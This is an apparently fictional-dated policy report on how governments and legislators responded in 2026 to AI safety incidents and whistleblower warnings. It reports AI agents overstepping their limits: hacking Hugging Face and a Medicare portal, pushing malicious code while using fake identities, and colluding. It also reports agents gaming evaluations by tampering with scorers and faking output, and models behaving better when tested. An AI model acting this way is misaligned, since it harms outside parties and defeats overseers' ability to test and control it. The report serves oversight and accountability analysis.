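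The American equivalent receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). This body was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation until the government renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Neither news organisation cites an official budget for either body, so the figures are approximate. If they are about right, the United States, where most of the leading developers are based, spends far less than Britain on its specialist body for testing their models.

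Access to unreleased models might explain why people join AISI, since salaries do not. According to Westminster Brief, a minister told the House of Commons in May 2026 that AISI was "one of the only labs in the world" to have worked with all the frontier companies before they released models. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits these pre-release tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities.

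The companies provide this access voluntarily and can withdraw it. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that AISI would not get to test the two companies' new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

### What 122 test runs showed

One of AISI's own tests went wrong in July 2026, and its account of the incident shows what an expert agency can find out for itself. The test used cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where an AI agent must solve a security challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that staff were comparing a new range with an existing one and ran seven models on them, 122 times in total. Staff gave the agents open internet access and switched off the filters that normally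 block dangerous hacking requests, to measure the most the models could do.

On 28 July AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test system through the Tor anonymity network. Staff began reading the agent's activity within minutes and shut down every run within an hour. They then searched the records of all 122 runs, using software and expert readers, and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

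AISI's totals make it possible to work out how the actions were distributed.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 8% | 19 |

The runs don't support a claim as precise as "Mythos 5 is seven times as likely as GPT-5.6 Sol to misbehave", because they were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts and materials it had left behind. Most of the 19 actions came from a single line of activity by one Mythos 5 agent, so the nine affected runs are weaker evidence than nine separate decisions to break the rules would be.

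The clean record of the other five models is weak evidence too, because they averaged about nine runs each. A model that misbehaved in one run out of ten would have about a 39% chance of no incidents in nine runs.

The test conditions also contributed. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended task. Nobody had told the agents to use the internet only for downloading tools, or not to deceive people. But some agents acted this way even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly, so the mistake in the instructions does not fully explain their behaviour. AISI does not yet know when the agents understood they were dealing with real people, or how far they thought the situation was fictional.

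The results therefore show that at least two advanced models could take harmful action against outsiders without being asked, but not how often this would happen with the filters on or in ordinary use.

An agency without technical staff could not have run this test and would have had to accept somebody else's explanation of the records. AISI's independence also helped, because it has no model to sell. OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed incidents of their own a few days earlier, and some commentators wondered whether they were publicity stunts to show off powerful products, Pinsent Masons reported.

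Its experts still made mistakes. They had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July, and nobody noticed for three days because AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. It has promised to add some and plans to have METR review the incident independently. An agency that tests dangerous models can cause an incident itself, so it needs an outside check as much as a company does.

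### What the institute can do with a finding

AISI had full control over its own laboratory. It stopped the tests, cut off internal access to the most capable models, alerted GitHub, the platform where the agents had been active, and helped notify the users the agents had contacted. It also began investigating the causes with Anthropic and OpenAI. But it could not require either company to retrain a model, limit its use or hand over records of similar behaviour.

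AISI can take its findings to ministers. In late November 2026 it wrote to tell the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this was accelerating. Lynch and Corbett report in *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* that he read parts of the letter to a committee of MPs on 30 November. The institute believed that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", but was "highly uncertain" about this.

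Unlike Ray LaHood when he announced NASA's findings about Toyota, Burnham kept the experts' qualification, but his own summary was firmer. He told the MPs, "We're at the tipping point". He also said that he had needed persuading to appoint an AI minister to the Cabinet, and that the minister, Kanishka Narayan, had raised everyone's understanding of AI far above its level a few months earlier. Someone in government has to prepare politicians to understand the risks that AISI's scientists explain.

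Ministers who accept a warning have few ways to act on it. Labour promised binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models in its 2024 manifesto, but the government had not introduced a bill by October 2026, according to Rough (2026), in *AI safety*. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets the government make regulations on AI safety, particularly about illegal AI-generated content, but the government had not yet used this power.

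Other British regulators can give orders, but each only within its own field. *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), a written answer to Parliament, listed data protection, competition, equality and online safety as areas where existing rules cover AI. The data protection regulator has shown that such powers can influence large developers. Ten of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made or promised changes after it examined how they used personal data, according to TLT's *ICO Secures Data Protection Improvements From Leading AI Developers* (2026).

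A model that deceives its testers might not break any of these rules. According to IT Pro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found that no British regulator has the power to test an AI system before release or block one that poses an unacceptable risk.

### If an insider went to the institute

Suppose an engineer at Google DeepMind in London tells AISI that the company's next model behaves better whenever it recognises a test. AISI's staff would understand the problem and could design an experiment to check the claim. But they would need the model to run the experiment, and Google DeepMind could decline to provide it. Asking for the model might also expose the engineer if few people outside the company knew it existed.

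The engineer would also have to consider whether the law protects a report to AISI. British law is broader than California's in one respect. The Employment Rights Act 1996 can protect a worker in any job who reasonably believes that someone's health or safety is in danger, even if the employer has broken no law. Employers cannot use a confidentiality agreement to prevent a protected report.

However, the protection depends on who receives the report. Someone reporting outside the company can get it most easily by going to a "prescribed person", a body that the government has officially listed for a particular subject. The list includes the data protection regulator and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees financial firms. AISI is not known to be on it.

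A report to a body that is not on the list can still qualify, but the conditions are stricter. The engineer would normally need to have raised the matter with the company first, or have good reason to fear retaliation or a cover-up, and an employment tribunal would have to agree that going to AISI was reasonable. A lawyer could make a good case for choosing the government's own AI specialists, but the engineer would not find out whether the tribunal agreed until after losing the job.

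Akin's *UK Whistleblowing Update* (2026) reports that the government is consulting on broader protections for whistleblowers. It also reports that the FCA, a regulator with legal powers, closed 395 whistleblowing reports between April and June 2026 and took significant action in 14% of them, or about 55. The FCA can, for example, restrict what a firm may do. Adding AISI to the list would make it safer to report to AISI, but would not give it the power to impose similar restrictions.

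AISI's own staff could face the same choice. They have signed strict non-disclosure agreements, and Mint's columnist writes that they discuss their concerns about new systems in private. A tester who thought ministers were ignoring a serious result would have no obvious technical body to take it to.

### What the House of Commons committee recommended

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee opened an inquiry into these gaps on 13 October 2026. It first heard former OpenAI and Anthropic employees, then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and ended with AISI and government officials, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). This order let MPs test insiders' accounts against the companies' without being engineers.

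The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, identifies ten gaps in British safeguards. The table covers the four that matter most to an insider and also draws on the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

| Subject | What the committee found | What it wants |
|---|---|---|
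| Model access | AISI depends on companies' cooperation | A duty on developers of high-risk systems to give independent evaluators meaningful access |
| Independent verification | Companies set different safety thresholds and judge whether they have met them | A regulator that can require independent checks of safety claims |
| Power to stop | Nobody can halt an unsafe model | Power to pause risky training and tests, delay or ban a release, and suspend a service |
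| Whistleblowers | Contracts, money and commercial pressure discourage staff from speaking | Protected channels for reports |

The committee also wants companies to report incidents and near misses. In September the chair of another Commons committee asked Narayan what reporting rules applied to incidents such as the July attack on Hugging Face (House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). At present, AISI might not hear about such an incident unless the company chooses to disclose it.

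The new powers would go to a separate regulator, because the committee thinks AISI should supply evidence and ministers should decide which risks are acceptable. Australia plans a similar division between a regulator and its own AI institute, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026).

This arrangement could create another non-technical regulator, though this one could consult AISI's specialists every week, whereas NHTSA had to bring in NASA for a single inquiry. If tips went to the regulator, its staff might not spot the ones that needed AISI, the same risk as with the European panel. If tips went to AISI, people with the right training would read them, but Parliament would have to make sure the law protected those reports.

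### The case for keeping the institute advisory

The government has not settled on how to regulate AI. In an earlier written answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan (2025) said that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use. In September 2026, he told the committee's chair that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026). After the committee reported, Burnham called for an international agreement under which independent experts could check how developers manage risks. For now, he has asked companies to be open and offered them AISI's help with evaluations, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The committee had warned ministers not to let seeking an international agreement delay safeguards at home.

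There are good reasons not to turn AISI itself into an enforcer. Anthropic and OpenAI let it switch off their filters for the July test, which revealed far more than a test of the public versions would have. A company may be more willing to do this, and to discuss its own near misses, with scientists who cannot fine it. Companies can respond minimally to legal force, as California's attorney general alleges OpenAI did when he sent it subpoenas. Giving enforcement powers to a separate regulator would preserve some of this trust, but companies would know that AISI's findings could end up in an enforcement case.

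However, companies have reportedly started to withhold models from AISI even though it has no power to punish them, which weakens this argument. Publicity might be a mild way to discourage this. In May 2024 the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked the next government to name any developer that did not submit its models for testing before release. That would embarrass a company without revealing anything about the model. A legal minimum for access would be stronger, and AISI could still negotiate for deeper access.

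British law would have the least effect on models that companies use only internally. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee acknowledges that most of the leading developers are based in the United States and China, beyond the reach of British regulators. Britain could bar a company from selling a model to British customers, but it would struggle to stop it from training the model or using it in its own offices in California, so AISI would still depend on the company's goodwill for those models.

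## The 2026 intrusions by AI agents and the officials who had to respond

The two best-known AI incidents of 2026 mainly involved models that OpenAI used only internally, but the models got into other organisations' computers. In June, an agent researching health spending accessed non-public files on a website of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. In July, agents under evaluation attacked Hugging Face. In both cases, the intrusion had already happened and the owner of the computers could confirm it, so officials did not have to weigh a forecast.

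### How news of the Hugging Face attack reached officials

The table follows the public announcements, including the dated updates in a notice from OpenAI (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What an official could learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| 7–13 July | OpenAI's agents worked together without permission and attacked Hugging Face | Nothing yet |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack | That it had happened |
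| 20 July | OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible | Nothing yet |
| 21 July | OpenAI published its notice | Whose agents they were |
| 29 July | OpenAI said that METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, would assess the agents' behaviour | That outsiders would see some of the records |
| 5 August | OpenAI gave a talk at a security conference | How the company had discovered its role |
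| 26 August | OpenAI published a report, as did METR and Redwood | What the agents had been trying to do |

All the announcements were addressed to the public. It is unclear whether either company privately told a government agency before 21 July, and California's SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack.

OpenAI was also slow to find out that it was responsible. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that the company discovered this when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them.

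### What the two reports covered

OpenAI's report ran to 37 pages and METR and Redwood's to 91, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI admitted that, weeks before the attack, it had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and escaping their test environments (Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026)). The behaviour had first appeared in May. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* adds that the company considered the attack as much a failure of alignment as of security, meaning that the models had pursued aims it did not intend.

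METR and Redwood examined what the agents did and why. Greenblatt (2026) explains in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work and arranged conversations with staff. The transcripts included the models' raw reasoning, the notes a model writes for itself as it works through a task. The investigators found that about 1,200 agents, each in a separate test environment, had helped one another cheat on the evaluation. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

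OpenAI did not pay for the assessment. According to METR's opening statement, reproduced in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions except where noted.

But OpenAI set the period they studied, and their agreement with the company limited them to the agents' behaviour, reasoning and cooperation. They did not assess whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the intrusion went or whether the planned fixes were adequate. They also did not check OpenAI's own report, which they had not seen before it was published.

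A regulator deciding whether to penalise OpenAI or restrict its tests would most want answers to the questions that METR and Redwood could not examine, but it has to rely mainly on OpenAI's own account for those. The company's admission about missed warnings is fairly credible because it is embarrassing, but its assurances about the fixes need independent checking.

### Why the agents attacked

In July, OpenAI said the models had acted only "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem". Fortune (2026) said they were looking in Hugging Face's data for answers that would let them pass a test. METR and Redwood found that the agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could trick or tamper with it. Some agents did want solutions to particular tasks, so OpenAI's July account was incomplete but not false.

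An official who read only the July notice might have told companies to store test answers more securely. This would do little to stop an agent that tries to deceive the scorer. An agent that succeeded could pass a safety test it should have failed, and a regulator that relied on the published score would not know.

Hugging Face's records could show what the agents did on its systems, but the best evidence of why they did it was in OpenAI's transcripts, which a layman could easily misread. For example, agents described others as "poisoned" when those others had seen an answer obtained by cheating, because they thought the scorer would disqualify any agent that had seen one. A layman could take the word to mean sabotage.

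More than 96 of the transcripts, over 7%, were also unreliable because they contained output that an agent had deliberately faked. Most of this deception was aimed at the scoring software. The investigators looked for attempts to deceive human supervisors and found them only rarely, though an official might reasonably mistake the fakes for such attempts. The fakes the investigators saw were also easy to notice.

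Even specialists had little time for this. Three investigators worked at OpenAI over a total of six days. If all three had spent eight hours a day only on the 1,300 transcripts, they would have had less than seven minutes for each, so they must have used software to sort them. A model's written reasoning may also omit what drove its behaviour. The finding on motive is much better evidence than a company notice, but a longer investigation with wider access might change it.

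The Decoder reported that METR had already argued that AI companies should log such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation. OpenAI chose to do this for one week of the agents' activity, without an order from any American agency.

### Ninety-two days in the Medicare case

The Australian case has a much fuller government record. On 23 November 2026, the minister for government services, Katy Gallagher, released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages at a senator's request. The table follows the chronology in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* and uses Australian time.

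| Date in 2026 | Who learned of the intrusion | How |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | Nobody, as far as is known | The agent accessed the files at about 4 or 5 am |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team | A review of old agent records |
| 10 September | Nobody in government yet | OpenAI emailed a public address for security tips at Services Australia, which runs Medicare |
| 11 September | Services Australia's cybersecurity team | A daily check of the inbox |
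| 15 September | More of the agency's executives, and the Australian Signals Directorate, a digital intelligence agency | Escalation, after staff had confirmed the weakness |
| 17 September | Gallagher and her senior advisers | The agency's head of cybersecurity briefed the advisers, and Gallagher asked for an urgent meeting, which took place the next day |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute | Contact from Gallagher's office and other officials |

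The news took 92 days to reach the Prime Minister's office. OpenAI apparently did not know what its agent had done for up to 54 of those days, and then knew for at least another 29 without telling the Australian government. The government took the remaining nine days to pass the news on.

A mandatory reporting deadline would mostly affect the 29 days between 12 August and the report. If they had applied to this incident from 12 August, New York's 72-hour limit would have brought the report forward by 26 days and California's 15-day limit by 14. Neither would have made OpenAI discover the intrusion sooner.

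The company may also have had an earlier chance to mention the incident. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles met Sam Altman about a week before the email, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. It is unclear whether Altman knew about it then.

Services Australia's staff handled the technical part well. They confirmed the weakness with their own security testers, took the portal offline that evening, and searched their logs for anything OpenAI had left out. They didn't need to understand how OpenAI's model worked to do this, because the evidence was on their own servers.

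They had more trouble recognising what was unusual about the case, which was that a company's AI agent had broken into a government website without being told to. They rated the impact as "low", which was reasonable for the damage, since there was no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. But the written submission to the minister did not identify any regulatory implications, and the agency had not contacted the government's AI specialists. On 19 September someone in Gallagher's office suggested contacting them, partly because "we will get asked when they were advised".

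Officials also worried about losing control of news of the incident. The head of cybersecurity planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about it without the agency's agreement.

### The hearing in Sydney and the planned law

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the intrusion public in late September. On 6 October a parliamentary committee questioned Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer. Altman had declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026).

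Kwon apologised and said OpenAI had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts first, but now thought it better to report "even with partial information". Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed the intrusion "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email. MPs got these answers by asking when the company knew and why it kept quiet, questions that require no technical training.

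MPs had no comparable way to check his statement that OpenAI had found no further security incidents involving Australian websites. The company was using its own models to search about 50 petabytes of records, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. The UK institute's American counterpart has a reported yearly budget of about $10 million, which would pay for about 20 days of that search. Anthropic told the committee that it had looked for similar cases on Australian government systems and found none, but MPs could not verify that either.

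The Australian Federal Police did not investigate. They said they had received no formal report of a crime and saw no need for further action, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Several Australian AI experts had called for a prosecution, but HeadTopics reports that the agent had broken no current law. Hacking offences generally require a person who intended to gain access and knew they had no permission. OpenAI had asked its agent to research medical spending, so a prosecutor would have struggled to identify anyone with that intent and knowledge.

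On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review by its agencies, but did not publish the full report. One was to consider a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to stop their models from doing harm, when harm results. Prosecutors would no longer need to prove that anyone intended the intrusion. Courts would have to decide which steps were reasonable, probably with help from experts. Lawyers could more easily use evidence that a company had ignored earlier warnings, as OpenAI admits it did before the Hugging Face attack.

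The government also plans a safety regulator that could penalise companies for failing to report incidents quickly or refusing independent checks of their models. The AI Safety Institute would carry out those checks. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the qualified people would come from and how anyone would know they were capable.

None of this was in force by December 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the review's third recommendation, which was only to "consider" mandatory reporting with a time limit. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendation created no new duty. The government expected to announce more details by the end of the year and introduce legislation in 2027.

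### What Washington did

The FTC used its existing powers over unfair or deceptive business practices. Its inquiry covering OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers became public on 30 September (Walker, 2026, *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*). The agency sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October, a spokesperson confirmed (CBS News, 2026, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Curi (2026) first reported the story in *Scoop*.

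Each demand was more than 50 pages long, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. The FTC asked for records of incidents and safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. It also planned to question senior executives, according to a source cited in Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*.

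The request for marketing materials suggests one possible case, in which FTC lawyers would compare what a company told customers about safety with what its incident records showed. A case based on unfair practices would be harder, because the FTC would have to show substantial injury to consumers that they could not reasonably avoid, and the most direct victims here were a software platform and government websites.

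FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson suggested in September that developers should be liable for harm when they instruct agents in cybersecurity tests that result in hacks. Under such a rule, officials would not have to work out why the agents carried out the hacks. The FTC is not known to have brought a case over the incidents by December.

In early September, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. No findings are publicly known. Congress can summon witnesses and demand documents, but it cannot fine a company, and Hawley may find it harder to obtain a subpoena after the Democrats' gains in the November elections.

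The White House chose a voluntary agreement. On 29 September, President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board committees, the Associated Press reported. Trump called it "morally binding", but no agency can enforce it directly. The FTC might still be able to act if a company publicly promised customers an audit and then skipped it, because that could count as deception.

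On 4 October Trump chose Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force". Clayton is the director of national intelligence and a former chair of the SEC (Combs, *Donald Trump says Jay Clayton will lead AI 'super intelligence' task force*, 2026). According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the Force would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies.

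Clayton is a lawyer, and his time at the SEC is relevant to an accord that relies on auditors. He also oversees agencies that know how to protect secret technical information. But he would need specialists to tell him whether an auditor had tested the right thing. It is not publicly known how many specialists the Force employs or whether it can demand records. Ferguson is a member of the Force, so it could draw on what the FTC learns. Engadget thought the Force seemed more interested in American leadership of the industry than in regulation.

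On 5 November, the Justice Department announced its own task force, which will work with Clayton. It targets foreign governments, criminal organisations and fraudsters who might compromise American AI, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Neither the Hugging Face nor the Medicare intrusion would fit that description well, because no outsider had told the agents to attack.

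### What a victim and a familiar offence make easier

Officials found these intrusions easier to act on than a warning about an unreleased model. A victim outside the company had its own evidence, and people knew what to do first once an intrusion was called "unauthorised access". Services Australia closed the weak point within a week of the email, without any explanation of why the agent had acted as it did.

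But treating a case as a familiar kind of problem can also narrow the investigation. Services Australia dealt with the Medicare intrusion as a website fault, much as the SEC examined Madoff for front-running because its staff knew how to investigate that. Repairing the website fixed one weakness but did not make OpenAI's agents less likely to break into other sites. To prevent the next intrusion, an agency has to find out how the company trained and supervised the agent.

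Officials still depend on the company involved for information about an intrusion. OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion in its own files, decided when to report it and chose which week of the Hugging Face incident outsiders could study. The FTC's subpoenas reduce this dependence because OpenAI and Anthropic must answer them, but the agency still has to know what to ask for and notice what is missing from the answers.

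An insider could have helped in the Medicare case with very little technical explanation. From mid-August, an OpenAI employee who had seen the security team's record could have given Services Australia the name of the website and the date. The agency's staff took only four days to confirm the weakness after opening OpenAI's email, so a tip could have ended the wait several weeks earlier. The employee's legal protection would have been less certain, because California's whistleblower statute covers suspected law-breaking reported to a government agency, and an Australian agency may not count.

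## Jacob Coxon's warning and the lawmakers who heard it

Jacob Coxon gave officials much less to work with than the victims of the Hugging Face and Medicare intrusions did. Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, were "gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Fortune (2026) reported that his post had over 150 million views within two days, and its reporter complained that such warnings leave the public unsure what to do next. Tom's Hardware's *AI leaders clash over safety fears* pointed out that he released no documents and did not explain how the harm would happen.

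On 5 October he repeated the warning to the New York City Council, which was considering its own AI laws.

### What a council member could check

Coxon joined OpenAI in 2023 and moved to Anthropic in May 2026. He worked on pre-training, the stage when a model learns from huge amounts of text, images and code. According to Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?*, he raised his concerns with his bosses at Anthropic and considered a safety job there, but felt that even that job would make him complicit in the race.

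The table sorts the main claims in his posts and testimony, as reported by Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), The Korea Times' *'Reckless' AI firms can't control models, says whistleblower* and CBS News' *New York City Council holds landmark AI oversight hearing*.

| Coxon's claim | Kind of claim | How a non-specialist could check it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models escaped a test environment in July and broke into Hugging Face | Incident | Read the accounts from both companies and METR |
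| Companies break things first and fix them later | Company practice | Compare the dates of failed tests, warnings and releases |
| Executives express more fear in private than to the press | Company practice | Question them under oath and ask for their messages |
| Nobody knows how to stop models developing goals of their own | Technical judgement | Ask specialists, who may disagree |
| AI systems will soon be able to improve themselves | Technical judgement and forecast | Find out how much research they already do, though this would not settle what comes next |
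| On the current path, humanity will more likely than not lose control of AI | Forecast | No check is possible yet |

The Hugging Face attack was the best-supported part of Coxon's warning, but council members could have learned about it without him. It showed that OpenAI had failed to contain its agents, but it did not show that no company knows how to.

Insiders can add most by describing company practice, but Coxon gave little detail about it. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* explains that he called the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure it operates under, but did not call it fake. A lawyer could do more with one email in which a manager overruled a failed test than with that general criticism. Coxon may have had good reasons for not supplying such an email, since he could have been sued for publishing confidential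 files.

### Who agreed with him

Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making models pursue the aims their developers intend, publicly agreed with Coxon. According to Newport's *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%.

Within days the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had also backed a slowdown. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for independent auditors, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and wanted governments to make the rules international. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips used to train AI, said the fears were "made up" and that there was no need to slow down. President Trump called the fears a "hoax", according to KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026), and suggested that he was a sufficient safeguard himself.

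### What the council asked

All 51 council members sat as a single committee. Meta agreed to take part, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed only after the council threatened to subpoena them, according to Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own* (2026). Elon Musk's SpaceXAI ignored a subpoena, and the council's speaker, Julie Menin, said she would go to court. Three of the four companies that appeared sent policy staff, and only Anthropic sent someone who tests models, Logan Graham.

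Menin asked each company for the probability of a worst-case catastrophe. Meta's Shane Cahill said he did not have the company's assessment framework to hand, according to Infobae's *Nueva York impulsa controles para la inteligencia artificial tras una audiencia* (2026). Google's Alice Friend said there was no rigorous way to estimate it. OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer said she did not know, and that 1%, 10% and 20% would all be unacceptable. Menin called this answer "flippant at best".

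If Dwyer had said 2%, the number would not have helped much, because the council could not have checked it and Friend's answer suggests that OpenAI could not have justified it either. But Dwyer also said that developers should not train a model unless they can make "an extremely strong case" that humans can keep it under control. A council member with no technical training could have asked to see that case for OpenAI's newest model, and asked who had approved it and whether anyone outside the company had read it. Judging the case would have required technical training.

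Menin did better with questions about money. She asked whether the companies would accept legal liability if a model killed or injured people, exposed confidential data or caused serious financial loss. Dwyer replied that OpenAI took its responsibility for safety very seriously, which did not answer the question. Only Google gave a fairly clear answer, according to World Journal's *4大AI巨頭代表視訊出席公聽會 拒為災難風險定概率*. Menin then asked the witnesses to raise a hand if their company had insurance against such a disaster, and nobody did. They may not have known whether their companies were insured, but a council can follow up by asking for the policy.

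### What a city can do about frontier AI

The council can pass local laws and override a mayoral veto with a two-thirds majority. It can also summon witnesses, though it needs a court to enforce a subpoena. At the time of the hearing, it was considering ten AI measures, only two of which had been formally introduced.

The most ambitious measure would ban companies from selling or deploying certain AI models in the city unless the models have outside validation and a "kill switch" that lets a human shut them down. The maximum fine would be $25,000 per violation, according to Shore News Network's *New York City Council Says AI Existential Threat*. Other measures would let people sue over foreseeable harm and protect employees and some contractors who report a substantial and specific threat to public safety. A person whose complaint led to a fine could receive 25% of it.

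A quarter of one maximum fine of $25,000 is $6,250, a small reward for risking a career in AI. But if the city counted each sale as a separate violation, a company with 1,000 business customers in New York could owe $25 million, and the whistleblower could receive $6.25 million. The definition of a violation would therefore matter more than the maximum fine.

Before the hearing, Menin said she wanted to ask the companies how a kill switch would work. An inspector could confirm that one exists and watch a demonstration, but an engineer would have to judge whether it stops every copy of the model and whether the model could interfere with it. If anyone can download a model, its developer cannot switch off other people's copies. Coxon thought that kill switches might help in the short term but that frontier development had to slow down, according to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher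 Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*.

The council cannot order that slowdown, because the companies can train their models elsewhere. It could make unsafe models harder to sell in a large market, but a court could strike down any city rule that conflicts with state or federal law.

So far, the city has dealt with narrower problems. In 2025 it created an office to audit the AI tools its own agencies use (New York City Council, 2025). The council has also voted 44 to 5 to ban businesses from using personal data to set individual prices, with fines of up to $1,000, according to Common Dreams' *New York City Fights 'Predatory Corporate Tactics' With Ban on Surveillance Pricing*. The city's consumer protection department would investigate such prices, and it can compare what two customers paid for the same television. Under the proposed AI laws, the department would also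 receive complaints about AI models, which it could not check with such a simple comparison.

### Choosing between experts who disagree

Council members who could not judge Coxon's technical claims still had to decide how much to believe him. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed that a layperson facing two disagreeing experts can look at their arguments, credentials, interests and track records, and at which of them other experts agree with.

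Goldman accepted that laypeople often cannot tell whether an expert's premises are true. But they can notice when one expert answers the other's objections and gets no answer in return. Coxon did better than Huang by this measure because he gave a reason and an example, and Huang rebutted neither by calling the fears "made up". One good counterexample would also refute Coxon's claim that nobody can reliably control a model's goals, but no company witness is known to have offered one. However, Goldman warned that a quick, confident reply may show only skill at debating. Comparing arguments is also less useful for judging Coxon's forecast, because even if nobody has a reliable method today, the chance of losing control depends on how fast models improve and whether researchers find a method in time.

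Goldman showed that the number of experts on each side means little unless they reached their views at least partly independently. Suppose a council member thinks there is a 50% chance that the danger is real, and that a researcher is twice as likely to raise the alarm if it is real than if it isn't. One warning raises the probability to 67%. Three independent warnings raise it to 89%, because each one doubles the odds. If the second and third researchers would have repeated whatever the first one said, the probability stays at 67%.

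The people who agreed with Coxon fall somewhere between these cases. Hubinger, Daniel Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher who also testified, have all worked on AI. But researchers in this field read the same papers and talk to one another, and Coxon met Kokotajlo before he resigned. They also agreed on less than the headlines suggested. Hubinger's "more than 10%" is compatible with Coxon's "more likely than not", but also with 15%. An executive who supports a slowdown has not endorsed any probability.

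Coxon's credentials show that he understands how companies build these models. He studied mathematics at Cambridge, won two medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and worked in pre-training for three years. He was not a safety specialist, so Hubinger's and Turner's credentials are more relevant to whether anyone can control a model. Huang knows a great deal about chips and the AI market, but this does not make him an authority on controlling models. No degree or job qualifies anyone to predict the loss of human control, because it has never happened.

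Interests are easier for a layperson to understand. Coxon quit two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, according to Curi, so he did not stand to gain from making the company's technology sound powerful. He could still have wanted attention, or have been sincere and wrong. Huang's company profits from the rapid growth of AI. The executives who backed a slowdown could also gain, since strict rules could keep out cheaper Chinese models, as Tom's Hardware noted. Money could bias people on either side, but a biased expert can still be right.

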